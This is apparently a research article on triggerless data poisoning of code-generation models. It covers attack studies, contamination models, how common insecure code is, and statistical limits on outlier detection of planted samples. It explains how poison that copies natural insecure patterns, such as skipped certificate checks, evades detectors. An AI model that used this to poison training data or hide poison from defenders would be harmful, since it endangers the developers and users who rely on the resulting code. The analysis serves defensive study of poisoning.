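# Huber contamination and the limits of outlier detection for triggerless poisoning of code-generation training data

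## Triggerless poisoning of code data and Huber's contamination model

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful samples in the data used to train a machine-learning model. Code generators, language models that write code from plain-language descriptions, are exposed to this attack because much of their training data comes from public websites where anyone can publish. An attacker who plants insecure code there can cause a model to write insecure code for ordinary users. In triggerless poisoning, the planted code does the same job as secure code would, its description is unchanged, and the attack needs no special word in the user's request. Most methods for finding planted samples look for outliers, samples that lie far from the bulk of the data by some measure. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how to draw sound conclusions from partly corrupted data. The usual starting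 point in that field is a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964.

### From training data to insecure code

A code generator learns from pairs of a description, x, and a piece of code, y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make y more probable given x, whether or not the code is secure. Over a whole dataset, the model learns to match how often different code appears for a given task. If three in ten samples for some task call an insecure function, a model that fits the data closely will call it in roughly three of ten answers drawn at random. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a lot of code and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. They often download that dataset from GitHub or Hugging Face, two large public hosts of code and datasets.

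Such data contain insecure code even without an attack. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the code model Codex, warned that a model could pick up "bad habits" from untrusted training data. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Manar H. (2025) trained one model on code filtered to remove detectable vulnerabilities and another on the unfiltered original. The model trained on filtered code produced fewer security issues at comparable functional correctness. "Clean" therefore has to mean unpoisoned rather than secure, and the clean distribution, D, is the distribution of all unpoisoned pairs, including those with accidentally insecure code.

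Deliberate poisoning of code models goes back at least to *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), which tested poisoned data on two code-completion models and found their general accuracy almost unchanged. Much of the work since then concerns backdoors. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoor attacks from poisoning without a trigger. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned samples carry a trigger, and the model writes insecure code when the trigger appears in a prompt but behaves normally otherwise. In triggerless poisoning, the attacker pairs ordinary prompts with insecure code, and the model then produces it for anyone who asks for that kind of task.

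A backdoored model can write vulnerable code far more often when a prompt contains the trigger. In one experiment in *Poison with Style* (2026), a backdoored model did so for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of prompts without it, compared with 3.4% for the original model on ordinary prompts. A trigger also gives defenders a feature to look for, since the poisoned samples share it and it is rare elsewhere. Triggerless poison has no such feature in the description, and the code looks like something a careless programmer might have written.

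### The attack study of 2024

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, describe a threat model for systems that generate code from descriptions. The attacker can alter a small part of the training data but knows nothing about the model's architecture and can't control the training or the later prompts. The attacker takes a clean pair of description and code, keeps the description, and replaces the secure code with an insecure version that does the same thing on ordinary inputs. In their example, the description asks for a secure network connection, and a change of two tokens (the small units into which a model divides text) makes the code skip its check of the server's certificate.

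The researchers assembled 823 pairs of descriptions and Python code, 568 with secure code and 255 with insecure code. They also wrote a secure equivalent for each of the 255 insecure samples, so that they could start from a wholly secure training set and raise the amount of poison step by step. The insecure samples cover 24 types of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. They sorted these types into three groups: mishandling of untrusted input, insecure configuration, and poor protection of data. They tested Seq2Seq, an older design trained from scratch, and two pre-trained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+.

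Each run used poison from only one group. With 20 poisoned samples, the contamination rate ε was 2.9%, which implies a training set of about 690 pairs, with the rest of the 823 held back for tuning and testing. The researchers then gave the models new descriptions of the targeted kind and inspected every answer by hand, because the usual analysis tools need complete programs. None of the answers was vulnerable before poisoning. After poisoning, the shares of vulnerable answers were as follows.

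| Model | Untrusted input | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 41.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| CodeBERT | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 8.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

Each cell is based on 33 or 34 test descriptions, and the headline figure of 41% is 14 answers out of 34. A single answer changes a cell by about three percentage points, so differences between neighbouring cells mean little. The trend across the whole study is more reliable. Cotroneo and colleagues ran 72 experiments with 5 to 40 poisoned samples, and the attack's success rate on the two pre-trained models rose by about 5.3 points for every five samples added. The highest success rate was about 81%, at a contamination rate just under 6%. The average over all rates and groups was 37.4% for CodeT5+, 24.2% for CodeBERT and 9.9% for Seq2Seq. The amount of poison and the choice of model each accounted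 for a little over a third of the variation in success, and the group of weaknesses accounted for less than 4%.

The poisoned samples made up 3% of the data but determined a third of the answers because they all targeted one group of tasks. Their share among samples for similar tasks (the local contamination rate) was therefore well above 3%.

The study also calls the attack stealthy because poisoning did not significantly change how closely the pre-trained models' code resembled the reference solutions. The average similarity moved by about 0.6 points for both models, with p-values just above 0.10. This supports the modest claim that a developer who watches overall quality would notice nothing. The test does not measure whether the poisoned samples stand out in the training data.

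### Larger models

These were small models even in 2024. The version of CodeT5+ used had 220 million parameters, while open code models now commonly have billions. Later evidence on the effect of model size is patchy, and much of it concerns backdoors.

*TrojanPuzzle* (2023) compared attacks on code-suggestion models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and found slightly lower success on the larger one, where the three attacks averaged between about 19% and 35% on a measure that allows ten suggestions per prompt. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) instead found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster on average. However, that result was statistically significant for two non-code datasets, and one model family, Gemma-2, seems to show the reverse trend.

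The most direct evidence for triggerless poison comes from models that Yan and colleagues built to test a scanner. They fine-tuned 84 attacked models of about 7 billion parameters from three families, half of them without a trigger, at contamination rates of 1% to 5%. Given clean prompts followed by the first token of the planted pattern, all the triggerless models produced that pattern as their dominant answer, so they had clearly learned it. But because the scan supplied the first token, we don't know how often the models would have begun the pattern on their own. The study's larger models, of 14 to 34 billion parameters, were all backdoored.

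*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that much larger models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1) gave more misaligned answers under a coding prompt as the share of insecure code in their fine-tuning data grew. This is only indirect evidence about poisoning, because the paper measured harmful attitudes in the answers, not vulnerabilities in code. Triggerless poisoning seems likely to work on models far bigger than those of 2024, but the attack rates of 2024 should not be assumed to hold for these larger models.

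It is also unclear whether the share of poison is the right quantity to measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data. If the number needed stays constant, the fraction ε that a defender has to find shrinks as datasets grow. However, those attacks were backdoors, and no clean document contains the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poison. Triggerless poison competes with every secure sample for the same task, which is a reason to doubt that a constant number would suffice if the number of secure samples also grows.

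### Three models of contamination

Huber's model describes the data that the defender sees as a mixture:

F = (1−ε)D + εW

Here W is the poison distribution, from which the planted samples come, and F is the observed mixture. Each sample independently comes from D with probability 1−ε and from W with probability ε. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019) point out in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* that D, W and ε are in general all unknown. The attacker may choose W with full knowledge of D, and the formula does not require W to lie far from D.

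Two contamination models stronger than Huber's matter for code. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) compares them by what the attacker is allowed to do and see. The total-variation model is named after total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of possible samples.

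| Model | What the attacker may do | Does the attacker see the clean samples drawn? |
|---|---|---|
| Huber | Add samples from W, remove none | No |
| Total variation | Add and remove, if F stays within distance ε of D | No |
| Strong contamination | Remove up to εn of the n samples and put anything in their place | Yes, all of them |

Adding poison fits Huber's model well. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2023) describes an attacker who publishes poisoned repositories and waits for a developer to collect them along with other data. This attacker removes nothing and does not know which other samples the developer will collect. There are two small mismatches. First, the number of poisoned samples in Huber's model is random. With 690 samples and ε at 2.9%, it averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.4, whereas an experimenter plants exactly 20. Second, an attacker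 may design the samples as a set instead of drawing them independently. Bateni and Dalalyan define intermediate models for both situations and show that fixing the number changes the worst-case error bounds little.

Replacing code, unlike adding it, can violate Huber's model. Huber's attacker only adds samples, so every kind of sample must keep at least 1−ε of its frequency under D. Suppose secure answers to one task make up 2% of the clean data, and an attacker replaces half of them with insecure ones. Only 1% of the data is now poisoned, but the secure answers have fallen from 2% of the data to 1%. Under Huber's model with ε = 1%, they would have to make up at least 1.98%, whatever W is.

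Huber's formula can still describe this attack, but only if ε is at least 50%, the fraction of the task's secure code that the attacker replaced. In general, if the attacker replaces a fraction r of the secure samples for a task, the smallest ε that satisfies the formula is r, however rare the task is. If the attacker replaces all of them, ε must be 1. Under the total-variation model, the poisoned distribution is only 1% away from D, because the attack moved one percentage point of probability.

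That model suffices when the attacker follows a rule fixed in advance, such as replacing half of the secure code for the chosen task. The strong contamination model is needed when the attacker reads the dataset before choosing which samples to change. Huber's model does cover replacement when the attacker picks the samples to overwrite at random, without regard to their content, because the remaining samples still follow D.

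Cotroneo and colleagues replaced secure code in chosen samples. Improta (2025) appears to have done the same in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, which tested several detectors on this kind of poison and found all of them unreliable. In that study, every additional 60 poisoned samples raised the contamination rate by exactly five percentage points, from 0% to 20%, which can only happen if the total stays at 1,200. Yet the study explains one of its detectors using Huber's mixture. The formula still holds in a weak sense, since any poisoned dataset is a mixture of a poisoned and an unpoisoned part. But Huber's model also assumes that the unpoisoned part follows D, and this assumption fails because replacement makes secure samples for the targeted tasks scarcer in that part.

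### What a defender may want to know

Work on poisoned data pursues four aims, which are easy to run together because "detection" can refer to several of them.

Sample-level detection decides which samples are poisoned, while dataset-level detection decides only whether a training set contains any poison. Estimating ε means finding how much of the set is poisoned, but not which samples. Learning well despite the poison means producing a model, or some other estimate, close to what D alone would have given. Perfect sample-level detection would also show whether there is poison and how much, and would help greatly with learning, but solving these other problems does not identify the poisoned samples. Bateni and Dalalyan give the example of an election poll in which some respondents hide their real opinion. A pollster may be able to limit the resulting error in the totals without learning who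 lied. In the setting they analyse, the plain average of all responses, with none discarded, is as accurate as any method could be, up to a constant factor.

Robust statistics is mostly about learning accurately from contaminated data. Diakonikolas and Kane want an estimate close to the true mean of the clean data, and they stress that in high dimensions one often cannot identify individual outliers even when together they shift the mean considerably. An algorithm can meet their standard while dropping some good samples and keeping some bad ones, so such a guarantee does not carry over to a tool meant to give a developer a list of poisoned files.

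The scanner of Yan and colleagues addresses another problem, close to dataset-level detection. It examines a finished model, without access to the training data, to detect whether someone has poisoned it. A developer may care less about poison than about insecure code of any origin. Removing every planted sample would still leave the model trained on D, where clean samples contain the attacker's insecure pattern at a natural rate p.

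For sample-level detection the basic measures are these. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. Many studies also give the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. The measures are linked through the contamination rate:

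precision = ε × recall / (ε × recall + (1−ε) × false-positive rate)

In a dataset of 10,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 90 poisoned samples and flags 495 clean ones, so its precision is about 15%. If only 10 samples are poisoned, the same detector's precision is less than 2%. Lift, which is precision divided by the precision of flagging at random, changes far less, from about 15 to about 18, so it allows a fairer comparison between experiments with different amounts of poison.

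Accuracy, the share of all samples that a detector labels correctly, is of little use here. Improta warns that a poor detector can have high accuracy when most samples are clean. In the example with 100 poisoned samples, a program that flags nothing is 99% accurate. A low false-positive rate can also make a detector look better than it is. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of backdoored code completion, uses 80,000 clean files by default, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 800 of them.

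## Does functional equivalence put poisoned code inside the clean distribution?

Cotroneo and colleagues describe their planted code as "semantically equivalent" to the secure code it replaces. Improta uses the same phrase and suggests that the statistical separation most detectors depend on "may not exist" for such poison. But doing the same job as clean code does not prove that poisoned code lies inside the clean distribution D, or that no outlier detector can find it.

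That argument assumes that the secure and insecure versions are equivalent, which is true only in a weak sense, and that code equivalent to likely code must also be likely, which is false. Poisoned code often does lie inside D, but this is because programmers write a lot of insecure code by accident.

### What "equivalent" can mean

Two pieces of code can be equivalent in their text, their results on a test suite, their results on ordinary inputs, or their behaviour on all inputs. For example, a program that connects to a server might have one version with certificate checking on and another with it off.

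| What has to be equal | Are the two versions equal? |
|---|---|
| Text | No, a couple of tokens differ |
| Results on a test suite | Yes, unless a test includes an impostor |
| Results on ordinary inputs | Yes, if the server is honest and its certificate is valid |
| Behaviour on all inputs | No, they treat an impostor differently |

With a legitimate server, both versions usually connect and exchange the same data. If an impostor intercepts the connection, the secure version stops with an error, while the insecure version sends the data to the impostor. The versions can also differ on ordinary inputs. Some legitimate servers, often internal ones, use self-signed certificates, which secure code rejects by default. This is one reason developers turn off the certificate check.

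Matching results on a test suite is a weaker standard still, since it depends on what the tests cover. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI systems for code, notes that generated code can pass functional tests and still contain insecure patterns. It also cites evidence that apparent gains in correctness often collapse once the tests include edge cases.

Sometimes "functionally correct" means only that the code meets a vague description. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the description asks for a column of hashed values (short fingerprints computed from data). One model used MD5, an outdated hash function, and another used SHA-256, which is still considered secure. The researchers count both answers as functionally correct, even though the two functions return values of different lengths for every input. Broken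 cryptographic algorithms are among the 24 weakness types that Cotroneo and colleagues planted, so some of their pairs may differ in this way too.

A secure and an insecure version of a program are never strictly equivalent. If they behaved identically on every input, any attack that worked on one would work on the other, so either both would be secure or neither would. Behaviour here has to include everything an attacker can observe, such as running time, because some flaws leak secrets without changing any result. The two versions therefore behave differently on at least one input, and program analysis can look for it.

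### Equivalence does not make code likely

D assigns probabilities to pairs of description and text, not to behaviours. Any program has countless equivalent versions that nobody writes. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, make this precise. Suppose that programmers could write a computation M in any of the equivalent forms C₁, …, Cₙ. The researchers expect one form, or a few, to be far more common than the rest:

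P(Cᵢ | M) ≫ P(Cⱼ | M) for the other forms Cⱼ

To test this, they trained language models on open-source projects and then rewrote code from other projects without changing its meaning, for example by turning a + b into b + a. For such swaps in Java, the basic model typically assigned the original about 1.7 times the per-token probability of the rewritten version. For a model that also adapted to patterns in the surrounding code, the ratio was about 8. Removing needless parentheses made no significant difference in the basic model. Still, some of these trivial edits changed the probability a lot.

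Security code shows much larger differences. *From base cases to backdoors* (Olaiya and Nadkarni, 2025) examined 118,749 calls that select an encryption method in Android apps, mostly apps that control household devices. About half of the calls gave the method's name as plain text. The study confirmed only 44 calls that built the name with string formatting and 6 that decoded it from a disguised form, though both figures are lower bounds. All three forms can select the same method, so an attacker who planted one of the rare forms would have code that is equivalent to a very common form but still conspicuous.

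Poisoned code doesn't need a secure equivalent to be likely under the clean distribution either. Its likelihood depends on the natural rate p of the insecure pattern, so a common insecure function would be just as inconspicuous if no equivalent existed.

### Four grades of being "inside"

The claim that poison lies "inside" the clean distribution D can mean several things. These meanings differ in the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a sample is under the poison distribution W than under D.

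| Relation of W to D | Density ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical: W = D | 1 everywhere | The attacker republishes a random selection of public code |
| Restricted: W is D limited to a pattern with natural rate p | 1/p for samples with the pattern, 0 for all others | The attacker republishes only public code that skips the certificate check |
| Reweighted: W is at most C times D, for some finite C | Varies, but never exceeds C | An AI model writes the insecure samples, in a style that is uncommon in D but not absent |
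| Partly outside: some samples are possible under W but not under D | Infinite for those samples | The samples carry a backdoor trigger that no clean sample contains |

If W and D are identical, then F = (1−ε)D + εD = D. Nobody could detect the poison, but the model would learn what it would have learned anyway, so there would be no attack. An attack that changes what the model learns must therefore use a W that differs from D.

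Restriction is the best case for an attacker who wants to blend in. Each planted sample looks exactly like a natural insecure one, and only the number of such samples is unusual. Among samples for the targeted task, the share with the pattern rises from p to p + ε(1−p), where ε is now the local contamination rate.

The value of p depends on whether it is measured across the whole corpus or only among functions that do the same task. About a fifth of the functions that Improta, Tufano and colleagues flagged had security issues, and about a quarter of those involved unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding saved data in a way that may run code hidden in it. That is roughly 0.24% of all the functions in their corpus, which gives a density ratio of about 420. If one function in a hundred rebuilds saved data, then p within that task is 24% and the ratio is only about 4. The ratio of 420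 goes with the contamination rate of the whole dataset, and the ratio of 4 goes with the local contamination rate within the task.

Attackers have their own habits, so real poison will more often be a reweighting of the natural insecure samples than an exact restriction of the clean distribution to them. Suppose p, the insecure share of natural samples, is 10% for some task, and AI models wrote 5% of those insecure samples. If an attacker has an AI model write all the poison, and the poison is otherwise typical, the density ratio is 1/(0.10 × 0.05) = 200, compared with 10 under exact restriction.

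Some evidence supports the assumption that AI-written code has its own style. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared functions written by people with functions that three AI models wrote from the same descriptions, and found that the AI functions were about half as long. They also trained simple statistical models on the code from each source and tested how well those models predicted code from the others. In Python, Java and C, the AI models' code grouped together, apart from the human code. The study compared large bodies of code, and telling the origin of a single short function may be much harder.

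The way researchers build a dataset can also introduce differences unrelated to security. In Improta's dataset, insecure samples average 50 tokens and secure ones 44. The secure set covers additional tasks, so the averages don't compare matched pairs, but a detector could still pick up the difference in length.

The last boundary, between very rare and impossible, is hard to observe. The support of D is the set of samples with probability above zero. If a form never occurs in n independent clean samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For a corpus as large as Olaiya and Nadkarni's, that is about one in 40,000. A defender who has never seen a form in clean data therefore can't tell whether its density ratio is infinite or just very large.

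### How common insecure code is

Most of the recent figures come from static analysers, which search code for known insecure patterns without running it. In their 2026 study, Improta and colleagues ran Semgrep, one such analyser, on functions written by people, and in their 2025 study they ran it on Python functions from The Stack, a very large public collection of code. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi ran another analyser, Bandit, on the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented functions from popular projects.

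| Study | Functions examined | Share with a security finding | Check on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues, 2026 | 285,249 in Python | 5.55% | Spot checks, no estimate of precision |
| Improta and colleagues, 2026 | 221,795 in Java | 3.00% | Same |
| Improta and colleagues, 2026 | 280,518 in C | 8.90% | Same |
| Improta and colleagues, 2025 | 4.4 million in Python | About 1.0% | 391 of 400 findings of all kinds were correct |
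| Xia and Alalfi, 2025 | 113,811 in Python | 6.1% | None by hand |

The two higher Python figures agree closely, but they are not independent, since the 2026 study also took its Python functions from CodeSearchNet. They probably differ from the 1% for The Stack more because of definitions than because of the code. Xia and Alalfi count a web request without a time limit as a vulnerability, whereas the 2025 study classifies it as poor practice. In the 2026 study, about half of the Python findings are missing checks for unusual conditions, and most of these have the lowest severity. About 1,800 findings are high-severity, so they affect at most 0.6% of the Python functions. The 2025 study also left out long functions, which have more room for mistakes.

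None of these studies measured how many flaws its analyser missed, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) gives estimates for three analysers on a Python training set. Bandit found 68% of the vulnerabilities that the researchers discovered, Semgrep 73% and Snyk, a commercial tool, 81%. These percentages exclude flaws that nobody discovered, so the true miss rates are presumably higher. A rough correction is to multiply the 1.0% for The Stack by the precision of 97.75% and divide by 0.73, which gives about 1.3%.

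In the same evaluation, Bandit's false-positive rate was 3.2%. If that means 3.2% of alarms are false, nearly all of Xia and Alalfi's findings are sound. But if it means Bandit flags 3.2% of secure functions, false alarms could account for about half of their 6%. Together, these results suggest that between 1% and 6% of public Python functions trigger a security rule, and that far fewer contain a serious flaw.

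*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) used version histories instead of analysers to study nearly 600 million file versions in The Stack's successor. Of these, 17% had newer versions, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes, which is about 3% of the whole. Even the deduplicated dataset contained code affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The researchers identified fixes by keywords in commit messages, so they missed bugs that nobody had fixed and fixes that weren't described as such. Most of the fixes they found were unrelated to security, so the 3% is not an estimate of p.

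For an attack on a particular task, the rate within that task matters more than the overall rate. For the running example, *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) counted 4,019 Python files from GitHub that call a popular function for fetching web pages, and 427 of them switched off the certificate check in the call. In a second sample, 471 of 4,124 files did so. The natural rate is therefore about 11%, and the density ratio for restricted poison is about 9. These figures come from a text search, which can miss less direct ways of disabling the check. They also include any file with at least one insecure call, even if its other calls are secure.

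Developers have been bypassing certificate validation for years. *TrustBase* (2016) cites an earlier study in which 8% of 13,500 popular Android apps were open to interception, and *Okara* (2026) found that bypassing validation completely was still widespread in Android apps.

Cryptography has even higher rates. *GitHub Considered Harmful?* (2022) found at least one misuse in 59.7% of sequences of calls to Java cryptographic functions. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (2021) found at least one in 52% of the Python projects it studied, though a rate per project is weak evidence of how often single calls are wrong. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (Andersson and Monperrus, 2026) found 7,473 misuses in 328 projects, about 23 per project. That count can't be converted to a natural rate without the number of correct uses, and the four analysers the paper compared differed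 widely in which misuses they covered.

For some tasks, the insecure version may be the normal one. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) studied a recurring piece of code on GitHub that lets outsiders read files they should not be able to reach. Popular chatbots, asked for such code without any mention of security, gave a vulnerable answer 76 times out of 80. This rate describes chatbot answers rather than a corpus, but it suggests that the insecure version was common in the models' training data. If p were also 95%, planted samples would be almost typical of D, with a density ratio of 1.05. But an attacker has less reason to plant a pattern that is already common. Even if half of the samples for the task were planted, the insecure share would rise only from 95% to 97.5%, whereas with p at 10% it would rise to 55%.

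### Patterns, vulnerabilities and a changing corpus

An insecure pattern is not always a vulnerability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes two research programs that both save results in Python's pickle format and reload them on the next run. Loading a pickle file can run any code that its creator hid in it, but in only one of the two programs could anyone other than the author influence the file. A reviewer counting vulnerabilities should therefore leave out the harmless program, but an estimate of the natural rate p should include it, because its code is an innocent instance of the pattern that an attacker might plant. Some of an analyser's false alarms about vulnerabilities are therefore correct detections when estimating p.

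Natural rates also change as AI models write more of the public code. In the 2026 comparison by Improta and colleagues, about 8% of ChatGPT's Python functions had a security finding, compared with 5.55% of the human ones written for the same descriptions. The gap was much wider for some weaknesses. Semgrep flagged possible command injection (letting outsiders run commands on the computer) 13,419 times in ChatGPT's functions and 2,243 times in the human ones.

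*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) scanned public GitHub files that developers had credited to AI tools, and found vulnerabilities in 16.2% of the Python files credited to ChatGPT. This figure is not comparable with those in the table because a file usually contains several functions. Both studies mostly concern older models. The 2026 study also tested a recent one, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced security findings on roughly a third of 600 tasks, but the researchers had chosen those tasks because they tend to cause problems. A value of p measured on code from before AI assistants may be much too high or much too low for a corpus collected today.

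### When the inference holds

Planted code lies inside the clean distribution D when the insecure version is reasonably common for that task and the attacker's samples resemble the natural ones in form, style and context. Skipping the certificate check when fetching a web page is common enough to meet the first condition. Functional equivalence to secure code matters only because it makes it easy to leave the rest of a sample unchanged.

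The description can still reveal a poisoned sample, because D is a distribution over pairs of descriptions and code. Code that skips the check is common, but it is probably much rarer under a description that asks for a secure connection, as in Cotroneo and colleagues' example. Their attack doesn't change the descriptions, so it can create such mismatches. When Improta extended their dataset, she rewrote the descriptions in generic terms to avoid exposing the poison, which makes the pairs more like natural ones.

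The inference fails when almost everyone writes the secure version, when the attacker uses an unusual form, or when somebody has already removed insecure code from the clean data. Cotroneo and colleagues began with a wholly secure training set, and Improta appears to have done the same. Unless their secure samples use the same constructs harmlessly, p is zero in those datasets and the poison lies outside the support of the clean data. Detection would be harder in public code, where p is often several per cent or more. The detectors that Improta tested were unreliable even in the easier setting, so overlap between W and D can't be the main reason they failed. They more likely failed because they did not measure the features that distinguish insecure code from secure code.

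## How well a detector could do if it knew both distributions

Suppose the defender knows D, W and ε exactly, although no real defender does. Any errors that remain come from the overlap between clean and poisoned code, so a better detector could not remove them.

### The limit for a single sample

Take a sample with density ratio r and probability d under D. Huber's mixture produces a clean copy of it with probability (1−ε)d and a poisoned copy with probability εrd. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the sample is poisoned is the poisoned share of the total:

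P(poisoned | sample) = εr / (1 − ε + εr)

If the defender knows D, W and ε, only a sample's own density ratio matters in judging how likely it is to be poisoned. Huber's model draws samples independently, so the rest of the dataset adds no information about that sample.

Over many samples, a detector's precision is the average of this probability across the samples it flags, so it can't exceed the highest probability that any sample reaches, except by luck on a small dataset. Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, state the same relation in terms of errors. The chance that a sample with a given value is clean is its local false discovery rate, and the false discovery rate of a flagged set is the average of its samples' local rates. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, endorses using the rate for the whole set to choose what to report and the local rate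 to show how certain each item is.

The best detector ranks samples by density ratio and flags those above a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other detector finds more poison at the same false-positive rate. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, use the related fact that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates for a test between two distributions is one minus the total variation distance between them. For a detector, the two errors are flagging clean samples and missing poisoned ones.

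Poison that exactly copies a natural pattern with rate p lies at distance 1−p from D, so the smallest possible sum is p. The defender achieves it by flagging every sample with the pattern, which catches all the poison along with a fraction p of the clean samples. With p at 5%, that means perfect recall and a false-positive rate of only 5%. The precision is much less impressive. The density ratio is 1/p for every sample with the pattern, so the formula becomes:

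highest precision = ε / (ε + (1−ε)p)

At a contamination rate of 1%, this gives the following limits.

| Natural rate p | Density ratio | Highest precision | Clean samples flagged per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 17% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% | 0.1 |

In every row, each planted sample could have come from D, and nobody could prove that a particular one was planted. Yet in the last row, a defender who flags the pattern is right nine times out of ten. Detection can therefore work even when the distributions overlap. Its precision depends on how the natural rate p compares with the contamination rate ε, and exceeds one half roughly when p is below ε.

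A stricter threshold can't improve these figures. All samples with the pattern have the same density ratio, so flagging fewer of them lowers recall without changing precision. When p is 5%, the detector with the lowest expected error would flag nothing, because each sample with the pattern is more likely to be clean than poisoned. A defender who cares more about removing poison than keeping data could still delete every sample with the pattern, which would remove about 6% of the dataset.

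Poison that differs from natural insecure code in other ways is easier to find. In the earlier example of an attacker who has an AI model write the insecure samples, the density ratio was 200 instead of 10. At a contamination rate of 1%, that raises the highest possible precision from 9% to 67%. If only some of the poison has an unusual style, the higher precision applies only to that part, and raising recall by flagging the rest lowers precision.

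Mixing local and whole-dataset rates in this formula can give a badly wrong answer. In the earlier example of functions that rebuild saved data, the natural rate p was 0.24% across the dataset and 24% within the task. If planted samples make up 0.1% of the dataset, they make up about 9.1% of the samples for the task. Using both local rates or both whole-dataset rates gives a precision of 29%, but combining the local contamination rate with the whole-dataset natural rate gives 98%.

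Concentrating poison on one task also helps the defender. Without poisoning, about 11% of files that fetch web pages skip the certificate check. If planted samples made up 1% of these files, a detector's precision would be at most 8%, but if they made up 20%, it could reach 69%.

### Detecting that a dataset is poisoned

Deciding whether a dataset contains any poison can be far easier than finding the poisoned samples. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 samples, the natural rate p is 5%, and the contamination rate is 0.5%. If the data were clean, the pattern would appear about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 69. With the poison, it would appear about 5,475 times, in 500 planted samples and 4,975 natural ones. The excess of 475 is nearly seven standard deviations, and one that large would occur by chance about three times in a trillion.

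A defender who raised the alarm whenever the count passed 5,240 would be wrong less than once in a thousand times, whether the data were clean or poisoned. But the defender would know only that about 500 of the 5,475 samples with the pattern were poisoned and could not tell which, so each sample would have only a 9% chance of being poisoned.

John Tukey suggested this kind of calculation in class notes from 1976. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells his story of a young psychologist who ran 250 statistical tests and was pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed calculating how many standard deviations the number of significant results is above the number expected by chance, and treating a value of 2 or more as notable. In the example of 100,000 samples, the value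 is 6.9.

For poison that copies a natural pattern, the expected excess in standard deviations is:

(number of poisoned samples / √n) × √((1−p)/p)

At a fixed contamination rate, the excess in standard deviations grows with the square root of the dataset's size n. With 1,000 samples it would be 0.7, too small to notice, and with a million it would be almost 22. The 9% stays the same at every size. More data of the same kind therefore makes it easier to tell that the dataset contains poison, but not which samples are poisoned.

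The defender can also use the count to estimate ε, the fraction of the data that is poisoned. In the example, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.35% to 0.65%. The only aim the defender can't achieve is detecting individual poisoned samples.

This assumes that the defender knows which pattern the attacker copied. Someone searching 10,000 patterns for an excess would have to require about 4.4 standard deviations to keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, and the excess here, at 6.9, is still well above that. An error in p, the assumed natural rate, would matter more. Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, note that even slight errors in an assumed clean distribution can substantially change the conclusions. Here, if the true natural rate were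 5.475% instead of 5%, a clean dataset would have the same expected count as the poisoned one.

A fixed number of poisoned samples becomes harder to detect as the dataset grows. With 250 poisoned samples in a million and p at 5%, the excess is only 1.1 standard deviations.

### The rare-and-weak model

Statisticians have studied the gap between detecting and locating most thoroughly for numbers that follow a normal distribution. In Donoho and Jin's model, each of n samples is a single number. Clean samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small fraction ε has the same spread but a mean of μ, which is the shift. This is Huber's mixture with a particular D and W:

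F = (1−ε) N(0, 1) + ε N(μ, 1)

The shifted samples are rare because ε is small, and weak because μ is too small for most of them to stand out. To see what happens in large datasets, Donoho and Jin express both quantities in terms of n:

ε = n^(−β), μ = √(2s log n)

Here β measures rarity, s measures strength, and log is the natural logarithm. A larger β means fewer shifted samples, and at β = 1/2 there are about √n of them.

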